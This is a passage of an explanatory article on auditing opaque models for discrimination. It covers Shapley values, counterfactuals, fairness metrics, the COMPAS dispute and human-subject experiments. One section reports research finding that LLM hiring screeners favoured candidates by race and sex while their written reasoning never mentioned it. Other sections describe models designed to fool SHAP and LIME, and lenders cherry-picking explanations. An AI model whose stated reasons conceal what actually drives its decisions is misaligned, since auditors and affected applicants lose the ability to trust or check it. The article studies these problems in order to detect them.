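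| XGBoost, default settings | 1,209 |
| Linear model, tuned | 949 |

The additive model did about as well as XGBoost, a popular opaque method, with default settings. But on an average dataset, the best method's error was 21% lower than the additive model's, and only 4% lower than Kumo-Tabular's. Developers therefore can't assume that a transparent model will be as accurate as an opaque one, even for data in tables. The benchmark doesn't settle the question for lending, because it averages over many subjects, some less noisy than loan repayment, and it fixes the data in advance, which leaves out the kind of improvement Rudin's team made in New York.

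Grote and Buchholz, in *Shaking up the dogma*, point out that nobody has proved that a general trade-off exists, and that Rudin's approach works best where data are already structured and meaningful. Even there, developers have to look for the right model. Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, compared 16 transparent methods on 216 datasets and found no stable ranking for yes-or-no predictions, so a lender disappointed by one transparent method has learned little about the others. Rudin's weaker proposal would at least make organizations look for a transparent model that suits their data.

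### Shapley values

If the lender insists on an opaque model, the auditor can use feature attribution, which gives each feature a score for how much it contributed to a prediction. The most common kind is the Shapley value, which comes from a 1953 method for dividing the winnings of a game among cooperating players. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) sets out the mathematics.

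The auditor needs to be able to run the model, and also needs one applicant's record and a reference population to compare the applicant with. For any set of features S, let v(S) be the model's average output when those features keep the applicant's values and the rest take values from the reference population. With d features in total, making up the set N, the Shapley value of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ over S ⊆ N∖{i} of [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

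The first bracket is the probability that exactly the features in S come before feature i in a random order. The second bracket is the change in the average score when the auditor reveals feature i after those in S. The auditor reveals the applicant's features one at a time, notes how much the average score changes when feature i appears, and averages this change over every possible order.

We can calculate Shapley values for a flagged applicant at our lender, with all applicants as the reference population. Since 35% of them are flagged, the average score is 8 − 3 × 0.35 = 6.95. Revealing the applicant's postcode lowers the expected score to 5, so the postcode contributes −3 × (1 − 0.35) = −1.95. The formula doesn't contain group membership, so revealing it changes nothing and its Shapley value is zero. (Some other versions of the Shapley value can be nonzero for a feature the model doesn't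 use.) The contributions always add up to the difference between the applicant's score and the average.

Income also gets zero, even though the formula multiplies it by 2, because this applicant earns the same as everyone else. So a zero doesn't prove that a model ignores a feature. The zero for group membership is better evidence because group membership varies between applicants. An auditor who got zero for every applicant could be fairly confident that the model didn't use group membership directly.

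The order in which features are revealed makes no difference in this formula, but it matters when features work together. Suppose a lender approves only people who have both a steady job and a clean record, and the auditor compares a successful applicant with someone who has neither. In either order, the first feature revealed adds nothing and the second adds everything, so each gets half the credit. If the auditor instead compares the applicant with someone who has a steady job but not a clean record, the clean record gets all the credit. Sarpong and Commey use a similar example to show that two attributions can disagree without either being mistaken.

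The auditor's choice of reference population matters for the same reason. The flagged applicant's postcode contributes −2.70 when the applicant is compared only with group A, and −1.20 when compared only with group B, where flags are common. An attribution is hard to interpret if the report doesn't name the comparison. Exact values also take a lot of computation. With 20 features, the calculation involves more than a million sets, so for most models software estimates the values from a sample of orders.

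A Shapley value of −1.95 shows that the lender relies on postcodes, but it doesn't show that postcodes are a proxy. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, proposes looking for proxies by comparing Shapley values between groups. At our lender, the postcode adds 0.75 to the average score in group A and subtracts 0.75 in group B. Ferrara's test trains a second model to predict each applicant's group from the Shapley values alone. For our lender, the second model could predict B whenever the postcode contributes −1.95 and A otherwise, and would be right 75% of the time, against 50% by chance. Ferrara takes any accuracy above chance as proof that the lender's model treats the groups differently.

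That conclusion depends on a strict idea of equal treatment. If group B had lower incomes, a lender that looked only at income would fail the same test. The test shows that a model relies on something that differs between the groups, which could be a postcode flag or the ability to repay.

### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the inputs that would have changed the decision. In Rudin's example, a bank tells an applicant, "if you had $1000 less debt, you would have qualified for the loan." To produce such an explanation, software searches for the smallest change to the applicant's record that reverses the model's decision. The software must be able to run the model but doesn't need to look inside it.

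Our flagged applicant has two simple counterfactuals. The applicant would score 8 with an unflagged postcode, or exactly 6 with an income of $45,000 instead of $40,000. Which change is smaller depends on how one compares moving house with earning another $5,000. Rudin makes the related objection that the smallest change may differ from person to person, for reasons the database doesn't record. A lender could also take advantage of having two true explanations by telling rejected applicants only about income, so that none of them would learn about the postcode flag.

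An auditor can avoid this by searching for every single-feature change that reverses a decision, or by comparing what different applicants would need. An applicant from an unflagged postcode needs an income of only $30,000 to be approved, so a flagged postcode raises the required income by $15,000 a year. This comparison is more informative than the advice to earn another $5,000, but it still shows only how the model treats postcodes, not how it treats groups.

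### Flipping the protected attribute

Auditors can also switch the protected attribute in each applicant's record, leave everything else alone, run the model again and count how many decisions change. This test would immediately show that the CORELS rule list uses sex directly. The model predicts that a 19-year-old man with no earlier offences will be arrested, and changing his sex to female reverses the prediction.

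Switching an applicant from group B to group A doesn't change our lender's decision, because group membership isn't an input. The lender can't fail this test, so passing is no evidence that it treats the groups alike. The same is true of any organization that deletes the protected attribute from its data and claims that its model doesn't take the attribute into account. Ferrara explains that deleting the attribute fails because other features still carry the information.

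The test would be limited even if group membership were an input. Switching only that entry leaves the applicant at the same address, but if group B mostly lives in the flagged postcodes, a member of group A would probably have lived elsewhere. Whether an auditor should change the postcode too depends on how group membership and address are causally related, which can't be determined from the model.

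### Comparing outcomes between groups

The auditor can look only at the model's decisions, without examining its reasons. This requires only a list of each applicant's group and whether they got the loan. Under a standard called statistical parity, the groups' approval rates should be equal. Our lender approves 40% of group B and 90% of group A, a ratio of 0.44. By the four-fifths rule, a common rule of thumb from US employment law, a ratio below 0.8 is a warning sign.

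Another standard, equalized odds, requires equal approval rates across groups among the people who would repay, and also among those who wouldn't. If 80% of applicants would repay regardless of postcode, the lender approves 90% of the applicants who would repay in group A and 40% in group B. If the flag does help to predict repayment, so that 90% of unflagged applicants would repay but only 50% of flagged ones, the figures become 94% and 55%. The lender fails the standard in both cases, so failing it doesn't show whether the flag helps to predict repayment. The standard is also hard to check, because a lender never finds out whether the people it refused would have repaid.

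Both standards are unreliable when groups are small. Suppose a lender approves each applicant with a probability of 65%, whatever their group, and only ten people from each group apply. Group B's approval rate would fall below four-fifths of group A's about a quarter of the time by chance. Ferrara therefore recommends statistical tests that account for each group's size instead of a fixed threshold. This matters most when auditors divide people by several attributes at once, such as race, sex and age, and end up with very small groups.

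Equal approval rates don't rule out the other problems either. Suppose our lender adds a second penalty, of 3 points, for people who rent. It applies to 60% of group A and 10% of group B, and nobody has both penalties. The lender then approves 30% of each group, so the ratio of their approval rates is 1. But postcodes account for most of the rejections in group B, and renting accounts for most of those in group A. The Shapley values would show this difference.

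US lawyers use the term "disparate impact" for claims that a practice is unlawful because of its unequal effects, even if nobody used the protected attribute. Federal support for such claims has weakened. *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* (Berry, 2026) reported in August that the Federal Trade Commission had stopped pursuing them, as other federal agencies had. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) describes a lawsuit that the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association filed in October, after the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau eliminated or narrowed three protections in its fair-lending rules.

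### Why none of these methods settles whether the lender is wrong

| Method | Direct use of group membership | Postcode as a proxy | Unequal approval rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the formula | Detects it | Shows reliance on postcode, but not its link to the groups | Misses them |
| Shapley values | Usually detect it | Show reliance on postcode; comparing groups shows the link | Miss them |
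| Counterfactual explanations | Detect it if the search includes group membership | Show reliance on postcode, but not its link to the groups | Miss them |
| Flipping group membership | Usually detects it | Misses it | Misses them |
| Comparing approval rates | Misses it | Misses it | Detects them |

An auditor could combine these methods to establish that the lender doesn't use group membership but does rely on postcodes, which are closely related to it, and approves far fewer people in group B as a result. A regulator would still have to decide whether the lender may use postcodes.

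Ferrara notes that a gap in outcomes may come from a legitimate feature, and describes a test for whether any gap remains among people whose legitimate features are the same. At our lender, the result depends on which features the auditor counts as legitimate. The whole gap remains among people with the same income, but it disappears among those who also have the same flag, because the lender treats both groups identically. The auditor has to decide whether postcode is a legitimate feature before running the test.

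If the loans are mortgages, the flag might mark streets that often flood, where a house is poor security. Or a manager might have drawn the flagged area years ago to keep group B out. The formula, the Shapley values, the counterfactuals and the approval rates could be identical in both cases. To tell the cases apart, the auditor would have to find out why the flag is in the model and what connects postcodes to repayment.

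## How reliable explanations are as evidence about a model

Our invented lender's formula is short enough that anyone can check an explanation against it. An auditor often can't do this with an opaque model, and the explanation may be wrong.

Researchers measure a stand-in model's accuracy by its fidelity, the share of cases in which it gives the same output as the original. High average fidelity can hide large differences between social groups. The stand-in that approved everyone in group A and refused everyone in group B matched 75% of our lender's decisions overall, but 90% for group A and only 60% for group B. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (Popoola and Sheppard, 2026) cites Begley and colleagues (2020), who found that explanations were systematically lower in quality for demographic minorities.

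An auditor can therefore compare the stand-in's fidelity across groups. Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026) write in *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* that a large difference can suggest someone chose the stand-in to make the model look fair. It isn't proof, because any imperfect stand-in will fit some groups better than others.

### When explanation methods disagree

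Different methods can also give different explanations of the same prediction. In *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set*, Rawal, Delaney and colleagues (2026) applied four common methods to a neural network that had predicted diabetes for one patient.

| Method | How it works | Features it ranked highly |
|---|---|---|
| Gradients | Measures how the output responds to tiny changes in each feature | Family history (towards diabetes) |
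| SHAP | Estimates Shapley values | Glucose (towards), body mass index (away) |
| LIME | Fits a simple linear model around the one prediction | Glucose and body mass index (towards), insulin (away) |
| Integrated gradients | Adds up gradients on a path from a reference record to the patient's | Glucose and body mass index (towards), blood pressure (away) |

A doctor asking whether the patient's weight had raised the predicted risk would get opposite answers from SHAP and LIME. Neither method is necessarily wrong, but the doctor still needs to know which to rely on, and research papers often don't help with that choice. Rawal and colleagues cite a review of about 300 papers that proposed new explanation methods, and a third of those papers evaluated their methods only anecdotally.

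*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) proves that three formal tests of an explanation's accuracy can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. One test, comprehensiveness, removes the features that an explanation lists and checks whether the model's score drops. Another, sufficiency, keeps only those features and checks whether the score stays about the same.

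Suppose a model adds 3 points of risk for anyone who has missed a payment or has large debts, with no extra penalty for both, and 1 point for a new job. An applicant with all three problems gets 4 points. One explanation attributes the score to the missed payment and another to the new job. Removing the missed payment changes nothing, because the debts still add 3 points, while removing the new job lowers the risk to 3. The new-job explanation therefore scores higher on comprehensiveness. But the missed payment alone would give 3 points and the new job alone only 1, so the missed-payment explanation scores higher on sufficiency.

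Shanklin and colleagues don't think that only one test is right. A list of features isn't a definite claim about a model until someone decides what the list is for, so that purpose should determine the test.

Shanklin and colleagues' main example is the notice that US lenders must send when they refuse credit. The official commentary says that the reasons must "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed choosing the reasons by a version of the Shapley value that compares the applicant with an approved one. Shanklin and colleagues imagine an applicant whose short credit history and high use of available credit together add 4 to the model's risk score, though neither adds anything alone. Late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. The Shapley value assigns 2 each to credit history and credit use, so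 a notice with room for two reasons lists late payments and inquiries. Yet correcting either credit history or credit use would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either listed factor.

If the credit-use figure was a clerical error, the notice gives the applicant no reason to check it. This matters for the argument that people need explanations to contest decisions, because a notice can correctly divide the score and still omit the entry most worth contesting.

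### The COMPAS dispute

The dispute over race in COMPAS, a proprietary score for the risk of reoffending, shows that conclusions about a model can depend heavily on the form of the stand-in model used to study it. ProPublica's reporters had scores and criminal records for thousands of people arrested in Broward County, Florida, but not the formula that produced the scores. They fitted a logistic regression to predict whether a defendant would get a medium or high score from race, sex, age, earlier offences, the seriousness of the charge and whether the person went on to reoffend. With the other factors held equal, Black defendants were 45% more likely than white defendants to get one of the higher scores.

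In *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction* (2020), Rudin, Caroline Wang and Beau Coker argued in more detail that the regression had misspecified the role of age. ProPublica had sorted defendants into three age bands (under 25, 25 to 45, and over 45), so its regression treated a 26-year-old and a 44-year-old as the same age. COMPAS scores, however, appear to fall with age along a curve.

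Suppose, for example, that a score depends only on age, and that 30-year-olds score 6 and 40-year-olds score 4. If 70% of the Black defendants in the middle band are 30 and the rest are 40, their average score is 5.4. If the proportions are reversed for white defendants, their average is 4.6. The regression treats everyone in the band as the same age, so it attributes the gap of 0.8 to race instead of age.

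Rudin, Wang and Coker estimated the age curve, subtracted it from the COMPAS scores and tried to predict what was left. Adding race to the other information barely improved their predictions. They concluded that COMPAS does not necessarily depend on race, except through age and criminal history.

Their objection gives good reason to doubt ProPublica's inference from the regression, but it doesn't prove that COMPAS ignores race. They couldn't see the formula either, and they lacked many of the questionnaire answers that go into COMPAS, so their reconstruction is also only an approximation. The exception they allow for criminal history is also large, because if police arrest Black people more readily for the same conduct, criminal history is a proxy for race.

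ProPublica also found, without relying on a stand-in, that among defendants who did not reoffend within two years, 45% of Black defendants had received a medium or high score, compared with 23% of white defendants. The age curve may help explain this gap but doesn't remove it. The company behind COMPAS answered that a given score meant about the same risk of reoffending for both groups. Both statements can be true because, as Popoola and Sheppard note, researchers have proved that several common standards of fairness can't all hold when the groups' underlying rates differ. People could settle the dispute about the regression by reading the formula, but they would still disagree about which standard COMPAS should meet.

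### Equally accurate models with different reasons

Suppose that in our lender's past records, everyone with a flagged postcode had also missed a payment, and nobody else had. A model that penalized flagged postcodes and a model that penalized missed payments would make identical predictions on those records, so we couldn't distinguish them by their accuracy. Their predictions would differ for a new applicant with a flagged postcode and no missed payments.

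A Rashomon set is a collection of models that perform about equally well. Rudin's argument about noise suggests that these sets are often large. An audit of one model is therefore weak evidence of how another with the same accuracy makes its predictions, and a lender that retrains its model may need a new audit even if its accuracy hasn't changed.

Explanations should show which features a model uses. Rawal and colleagues tested AXE, a method for checking whether they do. It takes the features that an explanation ranks highest for a person, finds the people in the dataset who are most similar on those features alone, and uses the model's outputs for them to predict its output for that person. The explanation's score is the share of predictions that are correct, which should be high if it has picked out the features that drive the model's decisions.

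Rawal and colleagues used three public datasets, covering German credit applicants, Florida defendants and crime in US communities. The models in the test decided by sex or race alone, but their builders had designed them so that SHAP or LIME would report an innocuous feature instead. The researchers then wrote competing explanations by hand, some correctly naming the protected attribute as the most important feature and others naming an innocuous one.

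The AXE test ranked the true explanation first in all ten combinations of dataset and model. True explanations scored between 0.955 and 1, and false ones between 0.68 and 0.765. Two older tests measure how much altering the important or unimportant features changes the output. One failed to rank the true explanation first in three of the ten combinations, and the other failed in seven.

This is a strong result for using AXE to choose between explanations, but someone has to suggest the true explanation first. These models were designed so that SHAP and LIME would miss it, and the researchers supplied it themselves.

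AXE also measures whether a feature predicts a model's decisions, which is not quite the same as whether the model uses it. For our original lender, an explanation that attributed decisions to the postcode flag would score 1 and one that attributed them to group membership would score 0.75, so the correct explanation would score higher. If the flag had applied to everyone in group B and nobody in group A, both explanations would score 1, because AXE cannot distinguish a protected attribute from a perfect proxy for it.

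### Cherry-picked counterfactuals

An interested party can use explanations to make a discriminatory model look fair. Even true explanations can mislead, as when our lender tells rejected applicants only about income. In an example from Hinns and colleagues, a lender tells a rejected woman that she would have got the loan if she had earned €10,000 more and worked two more years. She would also have got it if she had identified as male. The lender had said it preferred explanations with the fewest changes, so by its own rule it should have given her the explanation about gender.

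Hinns and colleagues use this idea to define cherry-picking. For a person x, a provider's models and search methods can produce some set of counterfactual explanations. A stated rule, such as "fewest changes first", ranks them, with a fixed way of breaking ties. An explanation e is cherry-picked if

rankₓ(e) > 1

so that the provider gave it although another explanation ranked higher. To apply the definition, an auditor needs to know the models, the search methods and the ranking rule.

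The researchers tested how well an auditor with all of this information could detect cherry-picking. They used US census data on income and a provider that avoided any explanation involving sex, relationship or marital status. When the stated rule was to make the smallest overall change, the auditor could detect the cherry-picking by checking ten people. Checking the same ten people revealed nothing when the rule was to change the fewest features, because many explanations changed equally few. The auditor had to check 100 people to find eight for whom a better explanation existed.

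Judging explanations by their general quality worked badly. Common search programs make random choices, so the researchers repeated the search with many different random seeds, which fix those choices. They made 100 pairs of runs, each with one run barred from using the sensitive features and one unrestricted run. In 25 pairs, the restricted run changed fewer features on average and so looked better than the unrestricted one. An auditor who saw only the quality scores could easily have mistaken deliberate selection for ordinary variation.

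Hinns and colleagues therefore want regulators and industries to settle the procedure for producing explanations in advance. Providers would disclose their settings, random seeds and computing budget, and would either use seeds declared beforehand or report results across many seeds. An auditor could then rerun the procedure and check that it gives the reported explanation. Even these measures can't rule out that the provider tried other procedures first and discarded the results.

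People who have only the explanations can do very little to check them, even by pooling them. One exception is when the stated model could not have produced those explanations. For example, if higher income helps women but hurts men in the explanations, the model can't be a simple weighted sum of income and sex.

### What auditors can check for themselves

Popoola and Sheppard argue that post-hoc methods cannot certify that a model applies the same reasoning to every group. An auditor can still use an explanation to find a suspicious feature and then investigate it in other ways.

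A company that knows it is being audited might give the auditor different answers from the ones it gives customers. One way to detect this is to use prior knowledge of the right answers. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues, 2025) studies an auditor who has independently collected cases with known outcomes. The auditor checks whether the company's answers treat groups equally and whether they are about as accurate as an honest company's would be. If the company has changed answers to hide a gap between groups, some of them will probably contradict the known outcomes.

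The auditor has to keep these cases private. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues prove that a company that knows exactly what the auditor expects can always find answers that look both fair and honest. Even when the cases are private, companies can often hide a gap of 10 to 20 percentage points between groups, as their experiments on employment records and photographs of celebrities showed. Raising the number of queries from 100 to 5,000 eliminated the hidden gap in one task, telling whether a celebrity was smiling, but some of the gap remained hidden in the other three. Honest models make more mistakes on harder tasks, so the auditor has to tolerate more errors, which leaves more room for altered answers.

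An auditor can avoid this problem by testing decisions that real applicants received, if reliable records of them exist. Small groups still make gaps hard to detect, so Ferrara recommends working out the smallest gap that an audit could detect in a group of a given size. For example, if a lender approves about 65% of applicants and the auditor has 100 decisions from each of two groups, the difference in approval rates must be about 13 percentage points to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. With 10,000 decisions from each group, a difference of about 1.3 points is enough. Finding no significant gap in a small audit is therefore weak evidence that the lender treats the groups alike.

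An auditor with access to a model's internals can also test the model by changing something inside it and seeing whether its decisions change. Researchers have tried this on language models that screen job applicants.

### Stated reasons and internal edits in hiring

Language models can give reasons for their decisions in ordinary language, which makes them look easier to audit than other opaque models. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested whether those reasons reveal the influence of race and sex. They gave models real résumés from information technology workers, changed only details that signalled race or sex, such as the name, and asked whether to interview the candidate. Every prompt included an instruction not to discriminate.

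With simple prompts, the gaps were close to zero. They grew when the researchers added realistic details, such as a company's name and a description of its culture, or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Interview rates then differed by up to 12 percentage points, and the significant gaps favoured Black over white candidates and women over men. The racial gap for Mistral Small 24B, an open model, grew from 2 points to 11. Three commercial models, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, showed racial gaps of 6 to 9 points when they were given a description of Meta and answered only yes or no. Gender gaps were generally smaller.

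Asking the commercial models to reason step by step before deciding removed the racial gap in that setting, but the gap returned when the models were also told to select the top 10%. The researchers searched the written reasoning for keywords and had GPT-4o review it, and found no mention of race or sex. They also tested Claude 4 Sonnet, a model trained specifically to reason, in a setting where it interviewed Black and female candidates at rates 10 to 11 percentage points higher. Changing the demographic signal reversed the decision for 63 résumés, and none of the reasoning for those résumés mentioned this effect.

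An auditor who relied on the written reasons would have concluded that these models ignored race and sex. Comparing the models' decisions showed that race and sex did affect them, and this required no access to the models' internals.

Karvonen and Marks next edited the internals of four open models. As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces long lists of numbers called activations. The researchers recorded the average activations for texts about Black and white people, and for texts about men and women. The difference between two averages gives a direction, u, along which the model appears to represent race or sex. They then changed every activation v to

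v′ = v − Σ (⟨v, u⟩ − b) u

where the sum covers the race and sex directions, ⟨v, u⟩ is how far the activation lies along a direction, and b is the midpoint between the two groups. The edit moves every candidate to the midpoint and leaves the rest of the activation alone.

The gaps fell below 2.5 points in every setting, and usually below 1. The edit also worked when the researchers removed names and signalled race only by membership of a college's alumni network, comparing two historically Black colleges with two mostly white ones. However, the edit lowered scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, by 0.1 to 3.7 percentage points, depending on the model.

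The edit is better evidence about why the models made their decisions than the written reasoning, because changing the internal representation changed the decisions. The edit may have removed more than race and sex, since a college also signals prestige and location, as Karvonen and Marks acknowledge. But they had found the race direction using a separate set of invented cases, so the edit is unlikely to have worked only by removing information about prestige. The edit requires access to a model's weights, so they couldn't use it to find the cause of the gaps in the commercial models.

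*Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues, 2026) supports some of these findings. Five models scored 60 résumés in a standard Japanese format, and candidates with women's names scored 0.16 points higher on a 10-point scale than identical candidates with men's names. The gap was statistically significant for four of the five models, and an instruction to ignore names and gender didn't significantly reduce it. Removing the names almost eliminated the gap, but that was inevitable because it made the male and female versions of each résumé identical.

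Real résumés contain other clues to ethnicity and gender. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026) tested 18 models on anonymized résumés written for Singapore and found that the models could infer ethnicity from languages and gender from hobbies. Résumés that suggested Chinese or white men did best, and those that suggested Malay or Indian women did worst, so the bias doesn't always run in the direction that Karvonen and Marks found. Asking the models for a rationale did not reliably reduce the bias and may have increased it in some models.

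*Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) presents a method for auditing model decisions about hiring, loans and university admissions. The method looks for characteristics that significantly affect a model's decisions but don't appear in its written reasoning. Auditors can use it to look for influences nobody had suspected, as well as race and sex.

There is less evidence for internal editing. Hoffstedde and colleagues didn't examine the models' internals, and the evidence for small gaps after editing still seems to come only from Karvonen and Marks's own experiments. Karvonen and Marks discuss an earlier attempt by Nguyen and Tan (2025), which removed information about race from two smaller models. It cut bias by only about half and worked poorly when the wording of the prompt changed.

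## Whether explanations help people recognise an unfair model

Unlike the researchers who edited hiring models, most people who see an explanation don't know what to look for and don't have the tools to test for it. A loan officer deciding whether to follow a model's advice, or an applicant whom a bank has just turned down, has to judge from what is on the screen. Experiments on whether explanations help people notice unfairness have produced conflicting results, partly because researchers showed participants very different explanations.

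### Seven claims about explanations and fairness

*A Critical Survey on Fairness Benefits of Explainable AI* (Deck, Schoeffer and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 175 papers, sorted their statements about explanations and fairness into seven typical claims, and raised objections to all seven.

| Claim: explanations... | Main caveat |
|---|---|
| help to achieve fairness in general | Fairness has many conflicting meanings, and a perfectly transparent model can still be unfair |
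| let people report whether a model meets a formal standard of fairness | Low importance for a protected attribute doesn't guarantee equal outcomes, because of proxies and real differences between groups |
| let people find the sources of unfairness | The analysis depends on assumptions, such as which people count as similar, that may be wrong |
| let people reduce unfairness | Removing the influence of a protected attribute can make matters worse if, say, test scores predict success differently in different groups |
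| inform people's judgements of fairness | Explanations can mislead, and the organization being judged often chooses them |
| make people see a model as fairer | This is desirable only if the model really is fair |
| let people apply their own ideas of fairness to decisions | There is little evidence that people learn when to overrule a model |

Some of these claims are about developers and auditors, whose methods and difficulties have already been described. Testing the claims about judgements, perceptions and decisions requires experiments on people. Deck and colleagues' search ended in September 2022, and most of the experiments below are newer.

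### Irrelevant detail

Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026) tested whether accurate but irrelevant information makes people trust a model they shouldn't in *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*. They built a deliberately crude model from the records of 20,000 people who took the US bar exam, which qualifies lawyers to practise. The model predicted that every Black man would fail and that everyone else would pass. It was right 93.7% of the time because nearly everyone passed, but predicting a pass for everybody would have been right 94.8% of the time.

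The experiment had 83 participants, who each predicted whether eight candidates would pass. Everyone saw the candidate's profile, the model's prediction and some basic information about where the model came from. Of the participants, 28 saw nothing else, and 27 also saw statistics about the model's accuracy. The remaining 28 saw those statistics, charts of how the candidate compared with others, and profiles of three similar candidates. All of this was true, but none of it revealed that the model used only race and gender. The profiles of similar candidates showed their real exam results instead of the model's predictions, which hid the fact that the model predicted every Black man would fail.

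People who saw the most detail agreed with the model 82.6% of the time, compared with 69.5% in the other two groups. They also trusted it more than people who saw the least detail. In written comments, 12 of the 28 people who saw the least detail mentioned a problem with race or gender, more than in either of the other groups. Nobody fully worked out how the model made its predictions.

The evidence that detail made people follow the model is stronger than the evidence that it made the model look fair. Participants rated the model's fairness in four ways, and only the rating for race differed significantly before correction for multiple tests. It averaged 3.9 out of 7 among people given the least detail and 4.8 in each of the other groups. A difference this large would arise by chance about 3.5% of the time, so it isn't significant after a standard correction for testing four ratings. With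 fewer than 30 people in each group, the researchers could also have missed modest effects on the other three ratings. No group saw how the model used race, so we can't tell from this experiment whether a relevant explanation would have helped.

In *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?*, Kaufman, Endres and colleagues (2025) did show people relevant information. In studies with 818 non-experts, they compared six displays of how features had affected a biased model's predictions, including SHAP and LIME charts. The better people understood a display, the more bias they perceived and the less they trusted the model. Stating each feature's contribution explicitly helped people detect bias, but only by about a fifth of a standard deviation. Simplifying the display also made people perceive more bias, even when they understood it no better, which fits Correll and colleagues' finding about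 excess detail.

The two sets of results are therefore compatible. People trusted a biased model more when they saw extra facts unrelated to its bias, and less when a clear display showed how it used its features. Kaufman and colleagues also found that they could raise trust without making the model fairer, by changing a display so that people perceived less bias, and a company could do the same.

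### Protected attributes and proxies

A chart of feature contributions can make bias obvious if one of the bars is labelled "gender", but our invented lender's chart would have a bar labelled "postcode". *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Goyal, Baumler and colleagues, 2024) compared these two situations in an experiment with 350 people.

Participants saw loan applicants along with a model's prediction of whether each would repay on time. The profiles came from real loans on the lending site Prosper, but the researchers invented each applicant's gender or university and trained the model on data that linked being a woman to late repayment. Some participants saw the applicant's gender, and others saw a university that might be a women's college. In each round of ten applicants, the model predicted that two of the five women and three of the five men would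 repay on time, so its approval rate for women was about two-thirds of its rate for men. Of the 350 participants, 206 also saw a chart of how much each feature contributed to the prediction.

People who saw a chart showing that gender counted against women rated the model as less fair than people without a chart did. A chart showing that attending a women's college counted against an applicant had no significant effect on ratings. Some participants seem to have taken this chart as information about the college. One explained a decision by writing that the applicant "didn't go to a good college".

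The charts also made people's own decisions less fair, whether or not they had noticed the bias. In both situations, people with charts approved fewer women than people without charts did, but about as many men. Goyal and colleagues suggest that the charts helped people rationalize the model's predictions rather than challenge them.

After the first round, the researchers told everyone that the model approved women at about 65% of the rate for men, and that this failed the four-fifths rule. They also identified the women's colleges for some of the people who had seen applicants' universities. Everyone then judged ten more applicants. Among people who saw universities and charts, the approval rate for women moved closer to the rate for men. People who saw universities without charts recognised the unfairness only if they had learned which colleges were women's colleges, and even then their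 decisions did not become fairer.

Goyal and colleagues also compared people who had both explanations and direct information about bias with people who had neither. Those who had both were better at recognizing that the model was unfair, but their decisions were no fairer. Telling people about the bias seems mainly to have undone the harm that the charts had caused. One participant who knew about the bias still wrote that "if the AI is discriminating it probably has a good reason to".

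Every group received some information about bias before the second round, so part of the change between rounds could have come from practice or from a survey after the first round that asked about fairness. The participants were not professional lenders, who might know more about which features predict repayment.

### Overruling a model without knowing when it is wrong

Someone who suspects a model of bias still has to work out which of its recommendations to reject. In Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl's *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022), participants read short biographies and decided whether each person was a professor or a teacher. They received recommendations from an AI system whose mistakes followed gender stereotypes. One group saw explanations that highlighted gendered words in the biography, another saw explanations that highlighted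 words relevant to the job, and a third saw no explanations. The first two groups received the same recommendations, so any difference in their behaviour had to come from the explanations.

People who saw gendered words highlighted thought the system was less fair and overruled it more often than people who saw job-related words highlighted. Gallaga's *When Should Humans Override AI?* reports a difference of 4.5 percentage points in how often the two groups overruled it. But the people who saw gendered words were no better at telling right recommendations from wrong ones. They labelled more women as professors, including some who were teachers. The system tended to make the opposite mistake, so this narrowed the gap between the error rates for men and women. Highlighting job-related words led people to accept more stereotyped recommendations and widened the gap.

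The gendered explanations made decisions fairer in the sense that errors were more evenly distributed, but they did not reduce the number of errors. A woman whom the group misclassified as a professor did not benefit from other women having previously suffered the opposite mistake. The result also depended on the system's bias being stereotypical. If its mistakes had favoured women, the same suspicion could have led people to widen the gap.

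### Which explanations lead people to object

People can complain about a decision even if they can't overrule it. In *Some Critical and Ethical Perspectives on the Empirical Turn of AI Interpretability*, John-Mathews (2021) studied which explanations prompt people to complain, using a randomized French experiment with 800 participants. They imagined that a bank's algorithm had refused them a loan of €1,500. The details of the case came from a real woman in a German credit dataset. The researcher's model refused her but would have accepted her if she had been a man. Half the participants saw a version in which the algorithm used gender, and the other half saw one in which it didn't.

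Within each half, 100 people received no explanation, 100 a scorecard listing the points for each feature, 100 a chart of Shapley values, and 100 a pair of counterfactual explanations. John-Mathews wanted to know which explanations had "denunciatory power", meaning that people who received them objected more when the decision was sexist than when it wasn't.

The Shapley chart did best, as people who saw it rated the algorithm lower on both fairness and trust when it used gender. Among people who saw the scorecard, 51% made a negative comment about the sexist decision and 35% about the one that didn't use gender, but their ratings barely changed. The counterfactual explanations made no difference, with 38% and 39% making negative comments. This is unsurprising, because these explanations mentioned only the size and length of the loan, which an applicant could change, and were word for word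 the same in both versions.

The counterfactual explanations also discouraged criticism. When the decision was sexist, 55% of people given no explanation made a negative comment, compared with 38% of those given counterfactuals. A bank that tried several kinds of explanation and kept the one that caused the fewest complaints would choose the counterfactuals. John-Mathews points out that the bank could conceal discrimination this way without intending to.

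The experiment was a less fair test of the scorecard. The scorecard gave men 39 points and women 37, but the applicant had 201 points and needed more than 210. Two extra points would not have got her the loan, so a reader could reasonably conclude that her gender hadn't decided the outcome. The weak result may be due to this example rather than to scorecards in general.

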